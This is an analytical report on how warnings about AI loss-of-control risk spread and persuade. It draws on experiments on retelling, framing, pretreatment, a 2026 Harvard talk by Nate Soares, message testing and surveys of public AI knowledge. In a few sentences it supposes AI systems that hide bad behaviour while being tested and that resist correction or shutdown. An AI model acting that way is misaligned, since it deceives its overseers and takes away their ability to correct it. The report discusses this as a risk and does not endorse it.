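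Losses in experiments can exceed 20%. In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) gave the first person in each of 14 chains four articles with equal numbers of positive and negative statements. The articles were about nuclear energy in half the chains and food additives in the other half. Each person wrote a message for the next. About 37% of the statements were lost at each retelling in the nuclear chains, and 35% in the food chains. At those rates, 16% to 18% of the original statements would survive four retellings. People also added new statements.

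The messages about nuclear energy became more negative as people passed them on, while those about food additives showed no clear trend. Nuclear energy is a "dread" risk, one that people see as uncontrollable, involuntary and potentially catastrophic. Loss of control over AI fits that description well, so messages about it would probably also become more negative as they spread.

Jagiello and Hills also tested a correction by splitting each chain in two at the sixth person. In one branch, that person read the four original articles as well as the latest message. The articles reduced the share of distorted statements to 20%, compared with 61% in the other branch, but did not make the messages significantly less negative. With only seven chains per topic, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate reduction in negativity.

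People with more prior knowledge were less likely to pass on negative statements, but in the nuclear chains this relationship could have been due to chance. Informed discussion may therefore help least with the most frightening risks.

Ordinary political news also loses content when people retell it. Carlson (2019), in *Through the Grapevine*, found that people who read another person's message about a news article learned less than people who read the article itself, unless the message came from someone like-minded and knowledgeable. According to WashU's *Through the Grapevine*, Carlson's later book adds that information becomes sparser, more biased and less accurate as it passes from person to person, but also more likely to get people to act. That may suit campaigners who mainly want people at a protest, but it should not satisfy those who want voters to tell a useful AI law from a useless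 one.

### A wrong first impression that sticks

People interpret new information using the first account they heard. *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* describes how people tend to pass on information that fits their first view of a risk and leave out the rest. This can strengthen a group's view even when the original information supported the opposite view.

A wrong idea of the danger of AI can make people feel safe too soon. Suppose a woman first hears that AI is dangerous because chatbots sometimes threaten their users. Companies train their systems to stop doing this, the threats become rare, and she concludes that researchers have solved the problem. But one worry about advanced AI is that training could teach a system to hide bad behavior when people might catch it. Good behavior would then be weak evidence of safety, and she would have no reason to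 suspect this from the explanation she first heard.

A bad introduction to a risk can also put off people whom a better one would have persuaded. Imagine that 400 people in a town of 1,000 would accept a careful explanation of a risk. A crude article reaches everyone first, persuades 50 of the 400 and puts off another 200 of them for good. The campaign gains 50 supporters, but the most it can ever have falls from 400 to 200.

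More awareness cannot solve this problem, since everyone who has heard of a risk already has a first impression of it. Nearly everyone in the United States already has a first impression of AI, but many may still have none of loss of control, and for them the order of explanations matters. The evidence that such impressions last is indirect. Jagiello and Hills gave people a correction during one short experiment, alongside someone else's negative message, so the experiment did not test whether an early mistake about AI survives years of better information.

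### Attention hazard and the race to build

Bostrom defines an attention hazard as a risk that arises from "the mere drawing of attention" to potent ideas or data, even if they are already known. An attacker has many possible ways to do harm and has to find the effective ones. If a government talks constantly about defending against viruses, an attacker may infer that viruses are a good place to start. The better the defenders are at identifying their worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an attacker.

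Secrecy also has problems, because trying to suppress an idea suggests that it is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

Warning people about AI can also make some of them want to build it. A typical warning is that AI could become extremely powerful within our lifetimes and that building it carelessly could be disastrous. People need the first claim to make sense of the second, but the first is easier to understand. Someone who takes in only the first may decide that their own country, or a company they trust, must build powerful AI before anyone else does. They have then adopted a "competition" frame, in which the important question is who builds it first, instead of the intended "caution" frame, in which haste could hurt everyone.

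Telling people only that very powerful AI is coming soon risks encouraging them to race to build it. Saying only that AI is dangerous, without explaining how, carries the same risk, because people tend to assume that anything dangerous is also powerful and important. It is safer to explain that an AI system could harm the people who built it, so winning the race would not protect the winner. That explanation takes longer and sounds more like science fiction. National security officials may be especially likely to see AI as a race, because their work is about staying ahead of other countries.

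The best-known example is Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which brought the risk of losing control of AI to a wide readership and, according to Transformer, partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. It is hard to say how much difference this made, because other people might have started a similar company without the book.

Evidence for a broader effect is weak. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents how often American politicians invoke a race with China to oppose regulation. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, said that the United States should out-innovate China instead of burdening developers with European-style rules. But a senator can want to beat China without having heard a warning about AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that talk of extinction increased hype and investment, and offers the simpler explanation that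 ChatGPT attracted the money and the faster development that followed made people worry about extinction.

The danger of inspiring new builders was probably greatest when few people took powerful AI seriously, since one more reader could be the founder of a major laboratory. By 2026, anyone able to finance such a laboratory had already heard of powerful AI. But general awareness of AI risk does not reduce the danger that a vivid description of a specific attack will point an attacker to that method. Bostrom warns that further discussion of even a public idea can add to the hazard by making the idea more salient.

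### Alarm that comes too early

In 2023, when AI extinction risk was in the headlines, some people who took the risk seriously worried that the publicity had come too early. The coverage made the danger sound close, but AI capable of causing a catastrophe might be more than ten years away. Until then, the public would see useful products and familiar harms, such as biased decisions and fraud. By 2028 the warnings could look silly and embarrass the politicians who had repeated them. Campaigners would find it harder to persuade people to listen just as the danger became real.

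How much credibility a quiet period costs depends on what people think the warning was. Suppose a listener gives even odds to two views, that a campaigner is right or that there is no danger at all. The campaigner says there is a 10% chance of catastrophe in the next five years, and nothing happens. The listener's confidence in the campaigner should become

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.47

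After five quiet years, the listener's confidence in the warning falls by only three percentage points, because the campaigner also thought that five quiet years were likely. If people had turned her 10% into 90% as they passed the warning on, the same five years should reduce the listener's confidence to 9%. A campaigner can therefore lose credibility because other people exaggerated her prediction.

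People who feared a backlash recommended saying plainly that nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive, that it may take well over a decade, and that some decisions and research can't wait. They also advised against picking fights with researchers who study present harms, because those researchers might later seem to have been right all along.

Others replied that AI would keep advancing so visibly that few people would think the warnings foolish. Skeptics of that reply pointed out that an impressive technology may come to seem harmless if it helps people every day and causes no disaster.

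So far, the evidence favors the optimists. AI kept improving, the break-ins of 2026 made the old warnings more relevant, and concern in Gallup's polls recovered from its dip. But the dip may have been a temporary loss of credibility, and it is not yet 2028.

### Crowding out present harms

Attention is limited, so talk of extinction might draw it away from discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs. Some critics add that this would suit technology companies, because speculation about future machines is less awkward for them than complaints about their current products.

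*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether stories about extinction make people less concerned about present harms. Its three online experiments had 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June. The samples were balanced for ideology and gender.

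Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about the existential risks of AI, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

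Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. The next table shows how the same headlines affected people's views of immediate harms. The adjusted P-value accounts for the number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

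| Judgment about immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
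| Their impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven effects is negative. It narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third study. In that study, people in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

The experiments are good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make people less worried about present harms, but weaker evidence about salience. Participants rated the risks separately, so they could rate both highly, as voters could in Pew's ratings. A reader who worries about bias as much as before may still think about it less often, and the experiments did not follow people through months of one-sided coverage.

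They also could not test what happens inside governments and foundations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who think that influential policy agendas can make well-documented harms less visible. The evidence from 2023 is mixed. Three of the four sessions on risks at Britain's AI Safety Summit dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, but President Biden's executive order, issued at about the same time, also covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs.

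*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues, against the critics, that one concern about AI usually strengthens another. The first study's result on capability fits this view, since headlines about extinction made immediate harms seem slightly more plausible too. But the effect was smaller and not significant in the third study, so the safer conclusion is that a person's concern about one kind of risk need not reduce their concern about the other.

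### The case for speaking anyway

Supporters of public advocacy reply that silence also does harm. According to Transformer, the AI safety field worked behind the scenes and left a vacuum that industry lobbyists, populist politicians and radicalized individuals filled. Leading the Future, a network of political groups that supports the AI industry, has reported raising more than $75 million. If people are going to hear simplified accounts of AI whatever the experts do, experts who stay off television and social media only leave those accounts to others.

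Some insiders had similar complaints. Asked in a survey about the field's mistakes, 17 prominent AI safety experts mainly criticized it for being too insular and relying too much on theoretical arguments. Akshyae Singh, who trains online video creators to cover AI safety, told Transformer that the catastrophic threats are not hard to grasp and that he can explain them to his parents.

John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, wants ordinary people to explain the danger of AI in their own communities. His career also shows why others are nervous about this kind of outreach. The Center for AI Safety hired him to lead its public engagement but parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that people who understood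 the risk would reasonably want to shut down AI development.

Communicators can avoid the fidelity problem by choosing an argument that still holds when simplified. One such argument is that experts disagree about whether advanced AI could kill everyone, and a needless delay would be a much smaller mistake than extinction, so companies should wait until somebody knows more. A listener can repeat this without understanding how AI works. But the same reasoning could justify stopping any technology that some experts predict will cause disaster, and a skeptical friend will soon ask what makes AI different.

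Another approach is to start with what people already care about. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that extinction messages have not led to lasting public action because people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and see no connection to their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 respondents, they recommend talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. The team works for organizations that campaign or advise on such issues, so independent tests would be useful. Focusing on nearer harms may also leave loss of control unexplained, and the commentator Anton Leicht fears that a popular movement would eventually drop extinction risk altogether.

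The argument that silence leaves a vacuum for others to fill is a good answer to concerns about dismissal and distortion, because careful speakers can improve a conversation that is happening anyway. It is a weaker answer to concerns about attention hazard, because a message that points an attacker to an effective method is harmful even if other people are already talking about the risk.

### When each problem should ease

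When a problem above has more than one mechanism, each mechanism has its own row in the table. "Evidence" refers to experiments, and the experiments on retelling were about subjects other than AI.

| Problem | When it should ease | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal as fringe | When more people have heard of the risk, especially from sources they respect | Argument |
| Distortion in retelling | Only when more people can discuss the risk competently, and perhaps less for dread risks | Evidence |
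| Wrong first impression | Only when more people can discuss the risk competently | Mostly argument, with indirect evidence from retelling |
| Inspiring new builders | When more people have heard of the risk, because fewer potential builders remain to inspire | Argument, with OpenAI as one example |
| Competition frame | Only when more people can explain why the winner of a race would also be in danger | Argument |
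| Pointing attackers to a method | Not at all | Argument |
| Alarm that comes too early | Only when more people can repeat the odds and the timing correctly | Argument |
| Less concern about present harms | No easing needed, since frightening headlines did not consistently reduce concern | Evidence |
| Less institutional attention to present harms | Not at all, since officials' time stays limited however many people know of the risk | Argument |

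## How persuasion changes when people have already heard the arguments

Nearly all American voters had come across something about AI by mid-2026, so a new message about its risks usually reaches people who already have an opinion. Political scientists have studied this situation for decades, mostly with other issues, and have found that a message's effect depends on how closely people follow politics, which arguments they have heard before, and what the other side is saying.

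### Zaller's model of opinion change

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller set out an influential model of opinion change called the receive-accept-sample model. People receive a message when they come across it and understand it, and then they accept or reject it. If they accept it, it joins the "considerations" in their memory, Zaller's term for reasons to take one side of an issue. Most people don't have a settled answer ready when a pollster asks for their opinion, so they sample the considerations that come to mind most easily and give a rough average of them.

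Attention to politics affects the first two steps in opposite directions. People who follow politics closely receive more messages but are also better at resisting them, because they know enough to notice when a message conflicts with their values. Suppose a shop owner who dislikes regulation hears that companies should need a license to train very large AI systems. He may accept this as common sense if he doesn't know what licensing involves, but if he does, he will recognize it as regulation and reject it.

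The chance that a message changes someone's view is therefore the chance that they receive it multiplied by the chance that they accept it once they have received it. The values in the next table are invented.

| Attention to politics | Chance of receiving the message | Chance of accepting it once received | Chance that it changes the person's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
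| High | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |

People who pay moderate attention to the news change their opinions most, because they follow it enough to hear the message but often don't know enough to resist it. Inattentive people would be easy to persuade but rarely hear the message, while attentive people nearly always hear it and usually reject it.

The pattern changes if a message becomes hard to avoid. If 60% of inattentive people received it, their chance of changing their view would be 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, the highest of any group. Rising salience could make messages about AI risk this hard to avoid, because steady coverage eventually reaches people who skip political news. But their acceptance rate would probably fall, since they would learn some of the counterarguments from the same coverage.

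Zaller's model also explains why a message can convince someone and still hardly change her opinion. If she has one worrying and one reassuring consideration about AI, accepting another worrying one raises the worrying share from 50% to 67%. If she has ten of each, it raises the share only to 52%. A warning therefore tends to move well-read people less, even when they find it persuasive.

Zaller's model is hard to test directly because researchers can rarely observe whether someone has received a message. Zaller mostly inferred this from how much people knew about politics. Moderately attentive people also aren't always the easiest to persuade. That depends on how prominent the message is and how strongly the most attentive people object to it.

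### Arguments people have heard before

Pretreatment is exposure to an argument before an experiment or campaign delivers it. Suppose an argument persuades 20% of people the first time they hear it and nobody after that. If it is new to all participants in an experiment, the measured effect will be 20 percentage points. If 70% have already heard it, only the other 30% can respond, and the effect will be 0.3 × 20 = 6 points.

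The argument had already persuaded 14% of the participants before the experiment began, so a researcher who judged it by the smaller figure might underestimate it. The smaller figure is still the right one for a campaigner deciding whether to repeat the argument, because it measures what repeating it would achieve.

In *Learning More from Political Communication Experiments* (2012), James Druckman and Thomas Leeper reported two studies showing that what participants heard before the main message can change an experiment's results. They controlled this earlier exposure in one study, and in the other it had happened naturally. They also suggested that the public may contain one group that keeps reacting to new messages and another, which they called dogmatic, that doesn't. A small average effect could therefore mean that everyone moved slightly or that a minority moved a lot.

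Because of pretreatment, familiar messages should have small effects on a topic that people argue about every day. But this applies only to arguments people have already heard, and they may know one argument about AI well without knowing another. Someone who has read about AI and jobs for three years may never have heard why an AI system that behaves well in tests could still be dangerous.

Repeating an argument can still make it more persuasive. In a 1979 experiment by the psychologists John Cacioppo and Richard Petty, people who heard a message three times agreed with it more than people who heard it once, but agreement fell again among those who heard it five times. Some repetition may therefore help people take in a difficult argument about AI, though too much may annoy them.

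### When both sides are talking

Most persuasion experiments give people one message and no reply to it, but in politics opponents answer. *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), by Dennis Chong and James Druckman, examines how competing messages change the effect of framing. A frame presents an issue by emphasizing one aspect of it. For example, a limit on building new suburbs can be framed as protecting open land or as hurting the local economy.

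Chong and Druckman ran experiments with adults and college students on two issues, managing urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally. They first had other people judge which frames were strong and which were weak. Some participants then read frames from only one side, some read frames from both, and some read the same frame more than once.

The strength of a frame mattered more than how often people encountered it. Repeating a weak frame did not make it more persuasive than a strong one. When people encountered strong frames from both sides, their opinions tended to end up near where they would have been without either. Competition between frames therefore reduced the effect of framing in some combinations but did not eliminate it.

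This suggests that experiments testing only one side's message overstate how much a message about AI risk can change opinion when opponents are also campaigning. Suppose a warning about loss of control raises support for slower AI development by 10 points, and a message about competition with China lowers it by 10. If people hear both, support may not change, and each campaign could wrongly conclude that its message had failed. If either campaign stopped, support would move 10 points towards the other side.

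Early campaigners had little organized opposition, so even a mediocre argument could have some effect. In a crowded debate, a campaign has more to gain from a better argument than from repeating its current one. The comparison with urban growth is imperfect because people can judge from experience what a new suburb would be like, but they have no experience of losing control of an AI system. They may therefore rely more on experts they trust than on the strength of the argument.

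### How long an effect lasts

In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman tested competing messages separated by days or weeks. Most participants gave more weight to the latest message because the effect of earlier ones had faded. People who processed the information more deliberately had more stable opinions and gave more weight to the earlier messages.

This gives some support to the worry that a bad first explanation can stick. The experiments covered weeks, so they cannot show that a mistake about AI would last for years, but they suggest that people who think carefully about a crude first account of AI risk are the most likely to keep it. People who barely listened will probably forget it, which leaves them open to a later explanation, whether better or worse.

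Zaller's third step may explain the fading. A woman who has just read about a dangerous AI system will think of it when a pollster calls, so her answer will be more worried than usual. A month later, she may still believe everything in the article, but her answer will reflect whatever she has read since. A survey taken right after a message therefore measures how people answer while the message is fresh, which can differ a lot from how they will answer on election day.

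### An evening at Harvard

The clearest evidence on familiarity and AI risk comes from a public event at Harvard University on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky on the danger of extinction from AI. Greg Kestin, who works on science education in Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may be better placed to understand human values because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

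*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of anonymous surveys that attendees filled in before and after the event. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Respondents gave these estimates under the assumption, stated in the question, that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

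The rise in the median makes the event look more persuasive than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the reported figures are the midpoints of those ranges, so the median jumps 20 points when the person in the middle moves up one range. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 went up and 6 went down.

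How much people changed their views depended on how familiar they already were with the arguments. The table omits the one person who had heard nothing about them.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered their estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
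| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The correlation between familiarity and the change in people's estimates was −0.38, where −1 would mean that more familiarity always went with a smaller or more negative change. Experts' estimates fell, but the fall comes from two people, so it may well be chance.

These results fit Zaller's model, given that everyone in the room received the message and only acceptance could differ. With reception set to 1, the invented values above give a 0.8 chance of changing an inattentive person's view, 0.6 for the middle group and 0.2 for an attentive person. The effect then falls steadily with attention, as it fell with familiarity at Harvard. Outside the lecture hall, people with little interest in AI risk rarely listen to an hour-long talk about it.

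Familiarity with the arguments had no significant correlation with people's estimates before the event, so the main explanation for this pattern probably isn't a ceiling effect, in which people who knew the arguments started with estimates too high to rise much. A ceiling did limit change on another question, whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Agreement rose from 93% before the event to 96% afterwards, though the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

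A more serious problem is that attendees answered the familiarity question only after the event, when someone surprised by the talk might have decided she had known little beforehand. That would create a link between low familiarity and large changes even if earlier exposure made no difference. Asking the question in the first survey would have avoided this.

The audience was also unusual. Its median estimate before the talk was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey, although that survey did not ask them to assume unimpeded development. In a national poll the same year, 70% of voters agreed that the risk should be a global priority, a much smaller share than at Harvard. Even the newcomers had chosen to attend a talk on a book with an alarming title, so newcomers elsewhere may be harder to persuade.

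The study had no control group of people who answered both surveys without hearing the talk. Some attendees may have raised their estimates because they sensed the speaker wanted them to. Such pressure would explain the average rise more easily than the differences between groups, unless newcomers felt it more. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them left because they were unconvinced, the measured average rise is too high. Soares was also evaluating his own talk, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the study.

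Newcomers also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole group. If that confidence lasts, the next speaker may find them harder to persuade, whether that speaker wants to alarm or reassure them. Kestin and Soares did not follow up with participants, so it is not known whether the confidence lasted.

### Reading about doomsday

Unlike the Harvard audience, who had come to hear about extinction, the people given warnings in another 2026 experiment had signed up for paid research about AI. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether anthropomorphic language, which describes AI systems as if they were people, changes what readers think of AI. The 718 American participants read excerpts from articles about language models or recommendation systems, in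 versions with and without such language. For 12 of the 13 outcomes, the evidence favored little or no difference between the versions.

The researchers also gave 97 other people a "Doomsday" packet to check that reading could change opinions at all in a single session. The packet contained excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms from AI. Participants answered questions before and after reading, and their answers counted only if they passed a comprehension test.

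Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which here show how many times more likely the results are if the packet changed opinions than if it didn't. The Bayes factor was about 147,000 for people's view of AI's overall effect on society, which became less positive, and about 37 for their confidence in safety testing, which fell. The evidence pointed to little or no change in views on whether AI would replace human workers, and was inconclusive for views on whether people could lose control of AI.

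The packet about catastrophe clearly changed people's general view of AI but not their view of losing control, possibly because many readers had already heard about loss of control and had little further to move. The researchers also used different statements on loss of control before and after the packet, to avoid repetition. If the later statements were harder to agree with, this could have hidden a real increase in concern. The questions on safety testing changed too, so the fall in confidence could partly be due to the wording. The question about AI's effect on society gives the firmest result because it did not have this problem.

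The analysis compared packet readers' answers with their own earlier ones and had no control group for this purpose. Still, a change this clear suggests that pretreatment, in this case more than three years of publicity about extinction, had not stopped warnings from moving American opinion by 2026. Hoes and Gilardi's crowding-out experiments, which did have a control group, found in 2024 that a few headlines could raise people's estimates of AI's capacity for catastrophe. The two studies are too different to show whether the effect of warnings had shrunk by 2026.

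Hou and colleagues concluded that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. So for someone writing about AI risk, a phrase such as "the model thinks" is probably less important than the quality of the explanation, at least for a reader who sees it once. Years of reading such phrases could have a larger effect, but the experiment did not test this.

### Everyday harms or extinction

Campaigners disagree about whether to talk about extinction once a general audience is listening. Trippenbach and colleagues, who favor talking about nearer harms, tested 18 short messages on Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

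Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups. They did somewhat better among people aged 18 to 24, ranking fourth of six themes. A message's theme mattered more than its presentation, although one badly received message pulled down the average for mental health. In that message, the speaker said AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real.

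The method forces people to choose, so it separates messages better than a scale that lets them rate everything highly. But it measures preferences between messages and can't show whether any message changed anyone's mind. A message could also come last in a strong set and still be effective on its own.

Familiarity may even make this kind of test give the opposite result from a before-and-after experiment. People may find a message about jobs compelling because they already agree with it, so hearing it again would hardly change their opinion. A message about extinction may seem less compelling because it is strange, yet change more minds if someone has time to explain it. This could be why newcomers at Harvard responded strongly to an hour about extinction, while survey respondents put single sentences about it last. The audiences were also very different, so the two results don't necessarily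 conflict.

Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which produced much of the opinion research behind their argument. The other two work for Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They argue against extinction messages but don't dismiss the danger, since they want to mobilize the public to support regulation that would also reduce catastrophic risks.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that laws prompted by everyday harms could also protect against catastrophe. For example, a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot might lead to independent audits or mandatory testing before release, which regulators could later extend to more dangerous systems. They acknowledge that such a campaign could lead only to age limits for chatbots. In that case, campaigning on the more popular message would do little about loss of control.

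Some campaigners have tried measuring persuasion with a question that doesn't mention AI. Before and after an article or video, they ask people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. Anyone who adds AI or moves it higher counts as converted. One of the researchers recalls that between 30% and 65% of people usually converted, and thinks the rate has probably fallen over time. A fall would be natural as awareness rises, because people who already put AI first can't convert. The test also measures recall as well as belief, since some people may list AI afterwards only because they have just read about it.

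### What to tell an informed audience

The Harvard results suggest that first warnings lose the most persuasive force as familiarity rises, and research on pretreatment gives a reason for this. Warnings can regain force when they contain something new. For example, the break-ins of July 2026 gave speakers evidence that no audience had heard before, so responses to older warnings are a poor guide to how people would respond to a warning about the break-ins.

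Correcting errors probably becomes more valuable as people hear more about a risk, because they have had more chances to pick up mistakes. This is an inference, since none of the AI experiments above tested a correction. Listeners also have different misconceptions, and a speaker addressing a crowd has to guess which ones matter. One group of campaigners built a chatbot that asks visitors why they think AI is unlikely to kill everyone and then answers their objections. Some early users complained that its answers were too long, and one said he became wary because the site was clearly designed to convince him. The chatbot's designers thought most users who gave it a score of zero were already convinced.

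Explaining policy should also become more useful. Most American adults want the government to keep AI under human control, but many of them may not know how it could. The experiments did not test explanations of a law, so this prediction too is an inference from what people want. Zaller's model suggests that such explanations would also lose some support. The shop owner who liked licensing when it was vague may oppose it once he understands it, and some listeners will follow their party whatever the explanation.

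Prompting action becomes more important when an audience already agrees. Nearly everyone in Soares's Harvard audience thought AI risk should be a global priority before he spoke, so persuading them further could achieve little. In the focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the threat to their own work as a political issue. They often thought it was up to them to retrain. Explaining how a law could help might change that, but another statistic about layoffs is unlikely to.

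The same researchers recommend starting with two groups: frequent AI users who fear for their jobs, and older, more affluent people who worry about society as a whole. Both groups follow the news closely and often take part in civic life. Zaller's model implies that attentive people like these are hard to persuade, but many of them are already worried and may only need something specific to do. Their answers about which message is most compelling can't show whether they would act. A better test would be to send different messages to randomly chosen groups and count the petition signatures from each.

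## How many people can discuss a technical risk competently

People can agree with a warning about AI, or sign a petition, without being able to discuss the risk competently. For loss of control, a competent person could state the claim that companies may build AI systems with goals nobody intended, and that people may then be unable to correct those systems or shut them down. She might say that a system could behave well only while people are testing it, which is a reason to worry, but that developers will probably notice such faults while their systems are still weak. She could also correct a common error, such as the belief that the danger depends on machines becoming conscious.

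To count such people, a pollster would have to ask respondents for all four answers in their own words and have someone score them. Established measures cover only parts of this ability, such as holding consistent opinions or understanding basic science.

### Organized opinions

*The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) examined how Americans in a 1956 national survey explained their views of the parties and presidential candidates. Only 2.5% relied on an abstract idea to judge politics, nearly always the contrast between liberals and conservatives. Another 9% mentioned such an idea but made little use of it or seemed unsure what it meant. The largest share, 42%, judged the parties by how they would treat groups such as farmers or workers, and 22.5% said nothing about policy at all.

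Converse distinguished between knowing "what goes with what" and knowing why. He expected most Americans of the time to know that communists were atheists, but he expected few to be able to explain why. In the same way, someone may know that people who fear advanced AI tend to want more regulation without knowing what those people think regulation would prevent. Competent discussion requires the second kind of knowledge.

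Many opinions were also unstable. When interviewers repeated a typical policy question after two years, about 13 people in 20 took the same side both times, and 10 in 20 would have done so by chance. On one question, about the roles of government and private business in housing and electric power, the answers almost perfectly fitted a model in which some people have a fixed opinion and everyone else answers at random. Under that model, 13 in 20 would mean that six people have a fixed opinion and 14 are guessing, seven of whom happen to give the same answer twice. Polls on unfamiliar AI policy questions may contain a similar amount of guesswork.

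The share with organized opinions has grown since then. Wattenberg (2019), in *The Changing Nature of Mass Belief Systems*, classified 29% of Americans surveyed in 2016 as people who judge politics by a broad concept. He put another 9% in a new category, "policy wonks", who mention at least three separate policies but no broad concept. The increase coincided with fiercer policy debate between the parties, so people may have learned from the conflict. Scholars disagree about how organized the general public's political thinking is, and Kalmoe (2020) warns against overstating it.

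Even Wattenberg's 38% doesn't measure how many people can discuss an issue competently, because people could qualify as policy wonks without giving any of the other side's arguments. One of them, a nursing home administrator, listed several objections to President Obama's policies but answered "No" when the interviewer asked what he liked about Obama or the Democrats, though he may well have known their best arguments.

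### Scientific literacy

Civic scientific literacy is the ability to find, understand and use scientific information in a public debate about policy. In *Civic Scientific Literacy in the United States in 2016*, Miller (2016) measures it with questions on basic ideas such as the structure of a molecule, DNA and simple probability. Someone who understands these ideas can follow a new subject years after leaving school. For example, most American adults had finished their education before stem cells became a political issue, but those who knew what cells and DNA were could usually understand news about the issue.

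In 1988, about 10% of adults knew enough to follow the science pages of the *New York Times* or an episode of the television program *Nova*. The share was 28% in 2008 and still 28% in 2016, when Miller's team surveyed 2,840 adults. College science courses were the strongest predictor. The share was 10% among people who had taken none, 40% among those who had taken one to three, and 62% among those who had taken four or more. People who already like science take more courses, so the courses may not explain the whole difference. But if they explain much of it, a publicity campaign is unlikely to raise the share quickly.

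Miller estimates that 17% of adults belong to the "attentive public" for science and technology, meaning that they are very interested in the subject and consider themselves well informed. This measures the size of an issue public, and some of its members may know less than they think.

The threshold in Miller's measure is a level of knowledge that a person has to reach, not a share of the population at which public debate changes. In a chapter for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Civic Scientific Literacy*, he writes that it does not represent an ideal level of understanding. He called the test "a minimal measure" when he presented earlier results in 1989 (Education Week, 1989). A stricter test would give a lower figure than 28%.

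The test is also a poor measure of what people know about AI. A chemist could pass it without knowing how companies train AI systems, and someone who follows AI closely might fail it. Mede, Howell and colleagues present a newer set of 14 questions in *Measuring Science Literacy in a Digital World* that also covers science media literacy. These questions may come closer to testing what people need when they see a claim about AI online, but a person can understand a claim without being able to argue about it.

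### What Americans know about AI

*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 American adults. Some questions were about "hallucination", the tendency of AI systems to make things up. The next table shows how many people correctly agreed or disagreed with five statements about it.

| Statement | Correct response | Answered correctly | Neither agreed nor disagreed |
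|---|---|---|---|
| A definitive answer from AI might still be wrong | Agree | 74% | 20% |
| AI that is connected to the internet will never make things up | Disagree | 68% | 24% |
| AI may give a wrong answer to a factual question | Agree | 66% | 25% |
| With a well-written prompt, AI will always tell the truth | Disagree | 51% | 31% |
| AI only makes things up when someone uses it in a bad way | Disagree | 49% | 36% |

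For every statement, more people chose the middle option than gave the wrong answer. This is fairly good news for communicators, because people with no view on a fact have no false belief about it to correct.

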